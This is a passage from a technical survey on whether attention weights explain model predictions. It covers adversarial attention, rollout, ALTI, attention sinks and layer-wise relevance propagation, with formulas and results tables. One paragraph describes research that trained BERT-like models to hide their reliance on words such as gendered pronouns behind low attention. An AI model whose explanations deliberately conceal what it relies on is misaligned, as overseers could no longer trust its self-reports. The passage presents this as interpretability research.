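$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + b), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\Theta \sum_t g_t h_t\Bigr)$$

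The parameters $W$, $b$ and $\Theta$ are learned, but the guide weights $g_t$ stay fixed for each text during training and testing. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared uniform guides with weights from the trained BiLSTM. They also let the small classifier learn its own attention. The last column below shows the full BiLSTM for comparison.

| Task | Uniform guide | Own learned attention | Guide from the BiLSTM | Full BiLSTM |
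|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.902 |

On all four tasks, the small classifier did best with the BiLSTM's attention weights, second best with weights it learned itself, and worst with uniform weights. The differences were tiny on SST and large on Diabetes. With the BiLSTM's weights, the classifier also did better on every task than a BiLSTM with uniform attention, and on IMDB it matched the full BiLSTM even though it processes one word at a time.

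Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights are not arbitrary and encode a measure of token importance that does not depend on the model. The inference is sound but limited, because such a measure reflects how important a token is for the task, while a faithful explanation must identify what this particular model relied on.

In the film review, the BiLSTM emphasized "waste", the very word that a word-by-word classifier would need to recognize a bad review. Yet shuffling the weights hardly changed the BiLSTM's own output. Its weights could be an excellent guide for another classifier while making almost no difference to its own decision, for instance because its hidden states are nearly alike, as Mohankumar and colleagues found on IMDB.

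Weights that work well as a guide might not identify informative words. The BiLSTM reads the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights can reveal its prediction. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe how this could happen in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, drawing on work by Bai and colleagues. If the meaningless tokens A, B and C are added to every document, attention may come to treat A as important for the positive class and B as important for the negative class. A small classifier that received these weights could score well by learning that a high weight on A means "positive". Nobody has shown that this explains the results above, but the guide test cannot rule it out.

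### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

The remaining test repairs what Wiegreffe and Pinter saw as the main fault in the adversarial search. Instead of looking for new weights text by text, they trained a complete second classifier, the adversary, whose own attention layer had to produce different weights on every text. For one text, with $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, the loss is

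$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

Training lowers this loss. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original's, and the second rewards different attention. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If the original gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the adversary swaps them, the KL divergence is about 0.83. At $\lambda = 0.0005$, the swap lowers the loss by about 0.0004, which offsets a change of only 0.0004 in the predicted probability. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows fastest when the adversary puts weight on words that the original ignored.

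Wiegreffe and Pinter tried a range of values for $\lambda$. For each task, they reported the adversary with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 (the maximum possible is about 0.69).

| Task | λ | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Average change in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
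| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Adversaries therefore exist with working attention layers and no real loss of accuracy. This answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own first objection, partly in Jain and Wallace's favor. The changes in prediction are also small when judged against classifiers trained with $\lambda = 0$, which were trained only to match the original's predictions and still differed from them by 0.008 to 0.032.

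The loss used to train those imitators had no attention term, yet their attention weights ended up close to the original's, with an average divergence between 0.04 and 0.10. A classifier trained to make these predictions seems to tend toward similar weights unless training pushes it toward different ones, and it can still make the predictions when that happens.

How far an adversary can change the attention weights and still perform well depends on the task. On Diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690, below the classifier with uniform weights. On IMDB, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.691, with almost no overlap between its weights and the original's, and still had an F1 of 0.888. Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention and found that for most tasks the predictions changed slowly at first. They accept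 this as support for the view that attention is easy to manipulate. On SST, the attention could change almost without limit without affecting the predictions. The clearest exception was patients with diabetes, which Jain and Wallace had also found to be an exception.

But the text-by-text search had made manipulation look much easier than it is, because it changed attention more, and predictions less, than any trained adversary could. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a phrase from a film review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The text-by-text search moved all the weight to a single token, while the trained adversary kept the weights of several tokens above 0.1. Both still predicted a positive review with a probability above 0.998.

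They then used the adversaries' weights to guide the word-by-word classifier. These adversaries were trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ and are more extreme than those in the last table.

| Task | JSD from the original weights | Adversary's own F1 | F1 with the adversary's weights as guide | F1 with the original weights as guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.753 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
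| SST | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were poor guides. They did worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDB, and on SST they also did worse than labeling every sentence positive, which would score 0.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training gives attention something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily replace.

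The Diabetes result is the weakest support for this, because that adversary was a much worse classifier than the original. IMDB is the clearest case, because the adversary there classified reviews as well as the original, yet its weights were of little use to a classifier that cannot combine information across words. Presumably its encoder had carried the evidence into the hidden states of uninformative words, and its attention then gave weight to those states. Its weights may correctly describe which hidden states it used and still be useless as scores for words. The loss also makes unhelpful weights likely, since it rewards the adversary for avoiding the words the original emphasized. If those were the informative words, the adversary had to put its weight elsewhere.

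Anemia is the outlier, because the adversary's guides were as good as the original's there. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most Anemia records are positive and that positive records tend to contain a few informative words, which are hard for an adversary to replace. They argue that this kept the adversary's weights closer to the original's than on the other tasks. But the divergence was still 0.576, compared with 0.615 on IMDB, where the guides failed. Scores on Anemia also have less room to fall, because labeling every record positive already gives an F1 of 0.78 and uniform guides give 0.873. The adversary may also have found other informative words in these records, which average more than 2,000 tokens. If so, Anemia would be an example of what Jain and Wallace had in mind, two very different heat maps that are equally good.

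### When a second explanation matters

Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries for some tasks, so they warn researchers against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects inputs to outputs. They add that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by explanation.

If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one does not undermine the first. People often give a sensible reason for a past action without reporting what actually went on in their heads, and Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions of explainability that require no more than this of a model. The right test is then to ask people whether they find the explanation plausible, and neither paper includes such a test.

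Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a reasonable demand if an explanation has to be faithful. If a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, we cannot tell from its attention how it uses the input. This is why they built a proper adversary. It also means that their second objection has little force against Jain and Wallace, who had said they were interested in faithful explanation.

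One could still argue that a text with several sufficient pieces of evidence has several faithful explanations, as Jain and Wallace had granted. But token attribution assigns each token an amount rather than just identifying sufficient evidence, so two lists that give "waste" very different amounts can both be right only if they measure different things.

The argument from the trained adversary also has a gap. The adversary has its own encoder and attention layer, so it is a different model. Its attention weights show that another model could reach the same predictions with different attention, but not that the original model's attention misrepresents the original model. Drawing that second conclusion requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and faithfulness gives no reason to assume this. Changing the attention weights inside one fixed model avoids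 this problem but is open to the first objection, because it creates combinations of states and weights that the trained model would never produce.

Grimsley et al. (2020) went further and argued, from the philosophy of science, that causal explanations from attention layers are impossible. As Bastings and Filippova summarize the argument, a causal explanation requires changing one variable while holding the others fixed, which can't be done with attention in a deep network. This claim seems too strong for the recurrent classifier, where Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed. It applies better to a Transformer, where changing the attention weights in one layer alters the hidden states in every later layer.

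### Replies and later assessments

The two camps moved closer over time. In 2020, all four researchers published a method that builds faithfulness into the model by using attention scores to select part of the text and having a classifier decide from that selection. Words outside the selection cannot affect the classifier directly, though the selection itself still needs explaining. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions and that there is no general answer. In her *Research Statement*, Wiegreffe concludes that "not all attention mechanisms are faithful", which is less favorable to attention than the title of her paper with Pinter suggests.

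Bastings and Filippova saw the successful adversaries as a sign that attention is not always faithful, but their main argument holds however the dispute is resolved. A developer who wants to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction can use methods designed for that purpose, including gradients and relevance propagation. Computing a gradient takes only one line of code. They also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. They left open whether attention is useful for other purposes, and cited a study in which attention trained on human judgments helped people finish a task faster.

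They also describe a more damaging adversary, from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), which trains a model to put little attention on a set of forbidden words, such as gendered pronouns, while still using them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary showed that the same predictions can come with different weights, but here the weights are misleading about which words the model uses. Jain and Wiegreffe list this result among the findings for BERT, a Transformer, so the problem is not confined to recurrent networks. It still takes deliberate training to produce, and the result does not show that ordinary training leads to similarly misleading weights.

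A 2022 survey by Bibal and colleagues found several studies that supported Jain and Wallace on text classification, but results more favorable to attention on other tasks. When a classifier reads a single text, attention works like a gate that lets more or less of each state through, which may be why its weights are hard to read as explanations. Bibal and colleagues consider attention more promising for syntax, where particular heads in Transformers follow particular grammatical relations. However, those findings describe what a head does in general and don't explain why a model made a given prediction.

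Transformers also make it harder to choose which weights to test. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads per layer has about 160,000 separate attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens. For BERT, researchers often use only the last layer's attention from the classification token, combined across heads, but this leaves out everything in the earlier layers. Jain and Wiegreffe thought that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions on the tasks researchers now care about, although it remained important for understanding how Transformers work.

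More recent work has not settled the matter. The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls the distinction between attention as mechanism and attention as explanation an active research question. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns that attention maps can look linguistically sensible even when the model is not computing the relation they seem to show. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the direct use of the weights as still debated and looks for ways to build them into established explanation methods. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* confirmed that its interventions had redistributed 16 to 24% of the attention before looking for effects on behavior. This check matters because an intervention that barely changes the attention would not be expected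 to change much else.

### How later papers use the critique

Researchers on both sides of the debate over attention as explanation have cited Wiegreffe and Pinter. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a paper on predicting which laws apply to a court case, draws on their argument to support using attention scores over sentences as explanations. It also removes the sentences with the highest scores and checks whether the predictions change. This is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's advice that researchers test attention for their own model and task.

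When they introduce AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter for the claim that attention alone is inadequate for understanding the full range of a model's behavior, and again for the claim that attention maps lack class specificity and give no meaningful interpretation of the final prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not make the second claim. They did not test class specificity, and they concluded that trained attention in their recurrent networks does learn something meaningful about how tokens relate to predictions. Jain and Wallace would have been the closer source for the second claim.

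In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a plain-language summary of their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) said that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset, and advised against a general verdict in either direction. The case for AttnLRP does not depend on their conclusion, because attention's lack of class specificity follows from the architecture.

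## From attention weights to token contributions in a Transformer

To turn a Transformer's attention maps into a score for each input token, one also has to account for what the value vectors contain, how the layers combine, and which output to explain. Researchers have proposed a correction for each, and the more recent methods combine several.

### Value vectors

As the "barking" example showed, a contribution also depends on the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score position $j$ in one head by the length of the vector that it adds:

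$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3. The first adds a vector of length 0.09. The second adds one of length 0.3, which is over three times as long, even though its weight is only a ninth of the first token's.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many of BERT's heads give very large weights to separator tokens, which mark where one piece of text ends, yet earlier work had found that changing these weights did not affect BERT's predictions. This is because the separators' vectors tended to be shortest where their weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely canceled out and the separators contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated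 (−0.06).

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between rarity and vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common, uninformative words mainly by making their vectors short.

Length ignores direction, however. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both get high scores. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore compare each vector with the sum it goes into. Their measure is called ALTI. If $T_j$ is what position $j$ adds to the output $y$ of an attention block, including the residual connection, its share is

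$$c_j = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries, which is less sensitive than ordinary length to the few very large entries found in many models. For example, suppose each vector has a single entry, and the terms 5, −2 and 1 add up to 4. Scoring by length gives −2 a quarter of the total contribution, even though it lowers the sum. ALTI gives the three terms 75%, 0% and 25%. Oddly, ALTI also gives zero to a term more than twice as large as the sum, such as a term of 9 in a sum of 4.

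### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives large attention weights but contributes little. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) counts the heads in which a token receives an average weight above 0.3 from itself and all later positions. In 64-token passages, the first token exceeded this threshold in 93% of the heads of Llama-2-7B and in over 98% of the heads of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

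The first token's content has little to do with why it becomes a sink. Sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). Many models put a special marker at the start of the text, but when Kiya and colleagues left it out, the first token was still a sink in most heads of four of the five models they tested. In the fifth, Mistral-7B, it was a sink in 3% of heads.

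Kiya and colleagues trace the effect to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that position's value vector unmixed with any others. To test this, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads in which that token was a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Giving the first token's key a different positional encoding made little difference.

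In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and rises sharply at about layer 2, where the hidden state at that position also becomes very long. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports the same combination in DeepSeek-14B, where sinks had hidden states several orders of magnitude longer than those of normal tokens but shorter keys and values. The model normalizes the hidden state before computing the value vector, so a long hidden state doesn't produce a long value vector. The same paper found tokens deep in the text that behaved normally until about layer 22 and then became sinks, so deleting the first token from a heat map doesn't always remove every sink.

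A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to has to put its weight somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports a related idea from Barbero and colleagues, that attention sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Developers have begun to design models to reduce sinks. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as examples, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several changes to the attention mechanism, such as gates, that reduce sinks.

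A sink can influence the output even when its contribution is small. In the earlier example, the token with a weight of 0.9 scored only 0.09. Removing it would raise the other token's weight from 0.1 to 1 and lengthen the vector that the other token adds from 0.3 to 3. The sink reduces the other token's weight, and a method that treats the attention weights as fixed cannot detect this effect.

### Combining the layers

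The vector at "dog" in a late layer also carries information from other tokens. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Its attention weights were nearly uniform above the third layer, and the last layer's weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each token.

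Their remedy is attention rollout, which treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that travels by that path, and adding up all the paths from an input token gives the token's score. Abnar and Zuidema first average the heads in each layer. They account for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix $I$ to the attention matrix $A$ and rescaling, so that every row still sums to one:

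$$\hat{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{l} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

Take a two-layer model that reads "dog" and then "from". The first row and column of each matrix belong to "dog", which can attend only to itself. In the first layer "from" gives "dog" a weight of 0.6, and in the second it gives "dog" 0.2:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

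Averaging each with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row holds the scores for the prediction made at "from". "Dog" gets 0.37, although its attention weight in the last layer is only 0.2. Of this score, 0.1 comes from reading "dog" in the second layer. The other 0.27 reached "from" in the first layer and stayed there. Without the residual connection, the score would have been 0.68.

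In the verb model, rollout raised the rank correlation with blanking out from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too slow for large language models.

Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found this to be far from accurate for BERT. They used vector lengths, and included normalization, to measure how much of each attention block's output came from other positions. This share averaged 18.8%, whereas rollout's split implies 48.6%. In the example above, giving attention a fifth of each layer's output instead of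 half lowers the score of "dog" from 0.37 to about 0.16.

Rollout also works badly with attention sinks. In a model with a causal mask, whatever rollout assigns to the first token stays there, because the first position attends only to itself. Suppose that every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.3 in each of 32 layers. Rollout splits the score equally between attention and the residual connection, so 0.15 of the remaining score moves to the first token in every layer. All the other tokens together end up with $0.85^{32}$, or about half a percent, and the rest goes to a token that adds almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that in other models rollout would favor early tokens, and that the weights would first need adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to.

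Even with a better split and no sinks, rollout uses only attention weights. If the value vector of "dog" were zero in both layers, its score would still be 0.37. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes this objection to attention-based scores in general and proposes Value Zeroing, a measure that covers the whole layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout but states that words like "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to how the hidden states change.

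### The chosen output

The rollout scores in the example would be the same for "barking" and "crying". This is acceptable for some purposes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps rollout for image models because rollout stays close to how the model routes information. However, rollout cannot explain why the model predicted one class over another.

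Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the calculation depend on the output by bringing in gradients. Their simpler version comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the chosen output $z_w$ with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the heads:

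$$\bar{A}^{l} = \mathrm{mean}_h\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial A^{l,h}} \odot A^{l,h}\right)\right], \qquad R = (I+\bar{A}^{L})\cdots(I+\bar{A}^{1})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The 2020 version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score propagated backward through the network, instead of the raw attention weight.

On the direct route from a head in the last layer to the output, the derivative with respect to an attention weight is $u_w \cdot W_O v_j$. This is the value effect from the "barking" example, and multiplying it by the attention weight gives the contribution. Gradient weighting thus includes the value vectors and the choice of output, which attention weights alone omit. In earlier layers, the derivative also reflects how later layers process the information, including through their feed-forward networks. The derivative is still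 local, so it vanishes where the output is saturated.

Setting negative terms to zero hides which tokens counted against the output. In the same example, "dog" contributed −0.2 to the logit for "crying", but after clipping it scores zero, the same as a token with no effect. A token that counts against the output can also get a positive score, because the method clips each head's contribution before averaging over heads. If one head contributes 0.3 through a token and another contributes −0.9, the total is −0.6 but the average after clipping is 0.15. Chefer and colleagues criticized rollout for giving high scores to contributions that should have canceled out, but their own method can do the same.

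Clipping prevents two negative factors along a path from multiplying to a positive score. One could also apply the method to $-z_w$, which reverses the gradients, to map evidence against the output separately. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui et al., 2024) keeps the clipping and restricts the calculation to heads that follow certain grammatical relations or attend to a fixed relative position. This removes some noise, but it assumes in advance which heads matter.

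### ALTI-Logit

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) split the output logit into parts that can be positive or negative. Their method, ALTI-Logit, relies on the residual connections, which make the final vector at the last position a sum of the original embedding, the attention updates and the feed-forward updates. If we treat normalization as a fixed scaling, the logit is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by $u_w$.

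Every attention update can then be divided among the positions it drew on. In layer $l$, position $j$ contributes

$$\delta^l_j = \sum_h a^{l,h}_{nj}\,\bigl(u_w\cdot W_O^{l,h} v^{l,h}_j\bigr)$$

This is the product of attention weight and value effect from the "barking" example, now summed over all the heads in a layer. The vector at position $j$ is already a mixture by then, so the method also needs the share $m^{l-1}_{js}$ of input token $s$ in that mixture. It gets the shares by multiplying matrices across layers, as in rollout, but with the ALTI contributions in place of the attention weights. The score of token $s$ is

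$$\sum_l \sum_j \delta^l_j\, m^{l-1}_{js}$$

Ferrando and colleagues give an example with the predicted word "time". In one layer, the vector at the second position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the vector at the third adds 4. The input token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so its contribution to the logit through this layer is $10\cdot\frac12 + 4\cdot\frac14 = 6$.

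The first factor depends on the output and can be negative, which rollout and its clipped version do not allow. The shares don't depend on the output, so if the 10 came entirely from the half of the vector unrelated to "upon", the token would still get 5. In tests on grammatical agreement, leaving out the tracking step made little difference overall, but the full method did better when the decisive word was far from the verb.

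ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions to the logit back to tokens. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains, the token scores add up to the logit, ignoring biases, only when a separate term for each feed-forward layer is included.

These terms can matter a great deal. In "William described this ___", Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron that raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The neuron does this after "this" and "that", so the input token responsible is presumably "this". ALTI-Logit credits the neuron's effect to its layer and none of it to "this". The shares have a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer can amplify what one token contributed to a vector and ignore the rest, but the shares calculated from the attention blocks don't change.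 Ferrando and colleagues recommend their method as a debugging tool to use alongside others, and advise against treating it as a definitive explanation.

ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights fixed, so it says nothing about why the model attended where it did.

### A model simple enough to solve

All of these corrections are approximations, and it is hard to see in a full Transformer what each one leaves out. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a classifier small enough to work out on paper what different explanation methods compute. It has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output, and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. The query always comes from a special classification token. With one head, the output is

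$$f = \sum_t a_t\,\phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = u\cdot v_t$$

where $\phi_t$ is the value effect of token $t$. An attention heat map shows only $a_t$. Lopardo and colleagues derive the exact gradient, and multiplying it by the token's embedding gives gradient × input:

$$a_t\,\phi_t \;+\; a_t\,s_t\,(\phi_t - f)$$

The first term is the token's contribution with the attention weights held fixed. The second comes from the token's key, through its attention logit $s_t$. This term is negative if $s_t$ is positive and the token's value effect is below the weighted average $f$, because attending more to such a token lowers the output.

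With the numbers from the "barking" example and a query from a separate token, $f$ is 1.2. "Dog" has an attention logit of zero, so its score is just its contribution of 0.8. For "from", the first term is 0.4 and the second is $0.8 \times 1.39 \times (0.5 - 1.2)$, or about −0.78, which gives a total of −0.38. The total is negative because "from" takes weight away from "dog", and this outweighs the support its own vector gives to "barking". The attention weight of 0.8 and the contribution of 0.4 don't reflect the weight taken from "dog".

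They also analyzed LIME, a widely used method that replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. For long documents, the score that LIME gives a token is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(a_t\,\phi_t - a'_t\,\phi'_t\bigr)$$

where $a'_t$ and $\phi'_t$ are the weight and value effect of the unknown-word token in the same position. LIME thus measures how much more a word contributes than its replacement would, and the choice of replacement affects the score.

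Both formulas contain $a_t\phi_t$, which is why attention weights often correlate with these methods but can also fail. If $\phi_t$ is zero, the output layer cancels whatever the token's vector adds, however large its weight. The weight $a_t$ then drops out of the LIME score, which Lopardo and colleagues count in LIME's favor. Gradient × input still leaves $-a_t s_t f$, because the token still reduces the other tokens' weights.

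LIME's formula has no term for this competition between tokens because the proof assumes that the exponentials of the attention logits stay within fixed bounds as the document grows. Each token in a long document then receives only a tiny share of the attention, and replacing one hardly changes the weights of the rest. An attention sink breaks this assumption, so the formula may not apply to the language models in which sinks are common.

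Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their algebra supports this for the small model, where both methods account for the output layer and attention weights do not. For deeper models they give one example, a negative film review classified by a six-layer model. The correlation between LIME's scores and the first layer's average attention weights was −0.42, or 0.67 using the absolute values of LIME's scores.

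## How layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through every operation in the network, including the feed-forward layers, which attention rollout leaves out and ALTI-Logit does not trace back to tokens. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of an image, and other researchers later adapted it to text. The chosen output logit starts with a relevance equal to its value. Each backward step divides the relevance of an operation's outputs among its inputs, until all of it has reached the token embeddings. A token's score is the total relevance of the entries in its embedding.

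### Conservation and the two basic rules

LRP aims for conservation, which means that no step creates or loses relevance. Number the layers from 0 (the embeddings) to $L$, and let $R_i^{l}$ be the relevance of entry $i$ in layer $l$. Then

$$\sum_i R_i^{0} = \sum_i R_i^{1} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{L} = z_w$$

Many attribution methods only require the final scores to add up to the output. LRP applies this condition to every layer and even to single neurons, which Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, call a particularly strong form of the requirement.

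In a linear layer, an output is $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where each $x_i$ is a single number. The ε-rule divides the relevance of $y_j$ in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(y_j)}\, R_j$$

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero and absorbs a negligible share of the relevance. An input that feeds several outputs receives relevance from all of them.

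A neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has an output of $3 - 2 = 1$. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2. If later layers give the neuron a relevance of 0.5, the inputs receive 1.5 and −1.

With a bias of 1, the output rises to 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the inputs still receive 3 and −2, and the bias receives the remaining 1. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as an extra neuron, so this relevance counts as conserved, but it never reaches a token. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if every bias in the model is zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check an LRP program for errors.

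Activation functions in feed-forward layers act on one number at a time, so the identity rule passes all the relevance of the function's output to its only input. This helps with the saturated function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(2, 0.5)$, where both gradient scores were zero. LRP treats it as a sum of 2.5 followed by a cap at 1. The output has relevance 1, the identity rule passes this back to the sum, and the ε-rule gives 0.8 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$.

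### What the total guarantees

A negative relevance means an input counted against the chosen output. In the linear neuron, setting the second input to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3, which matches that input's relevance of −2. Relevance does not match leave-one-out in this way for nonlinear functions. In the capped sum, $x_1$ has a relevance of 0.8, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.5.

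Conservation puts the scores on the same scale as the logit. If the logit is 8 and a token scores 2, the token accounts for a quarter of the total. But many different sets of scores have the same total. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would also satisfy conservation in the linear neuron, even though the second input lowers the output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also require a rule to approximate the original function's behavior as closely as possible.

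The total also does not limit the size of the individual scores. A residual connection that adds 1,001 and −1,000 produces an output of 1 and relevances of 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues use a similar example to show that individual scores can become very large even when the rules conserve their total.

The sum of the relevance scores depends on the logit's arbitrary zero point. Starting from the difference between two logits avoids this, and the scores then add up to that difference, apart from what biases absorb. Arras and colleagues do this to explain why a model gives a singular verb a higher logit than a plural one.

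### The Taylor view and gradient × input

Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function near some reference point with a linear approximation. For an operation $g$ and a reference point $\tilde{x}$, one can write

$$g(x) = \sum_i J_i\, x_i + \tilde{b}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})$$

The term $\tilde{b}$ contains everything the sum misses, including the approximation error. Each input receives the share $J_i x_i / g(x)$ of the output's relevance, and $\tilde{b}$ acts like a bias. In a linear layer, the derivatives are the weights, so every reference point leads to the ε-rule. For a nonlinear operation, the result depends on the reference point and on the treatment of $\tilde{b}$. The method can let $\tilde{b}$ absorb relevance, leave it out, or divide it among the inputs.

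Choosing the actual input as the reference point gives gradient × input for that single operation. On linear layers, the two methods therefore agree. If $f$ is the chosen output and $R_j = y_j\, \partial f/\partial y_j$, the chain rule gives

$$x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j}\, R_j$$

This is the ε-rule with ε set to zero.

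The methods differ at activation functions, where gradient × input uses the slope $g'(y)$ and the identity rule uses the ratio $g(y)/y$. For the capped sum, the slope at 2.5 is 0 and the ratio is 0.4. For ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the slope and ratio are equal, so both methods give the same scores in a network with only linear layers and ReLUs.

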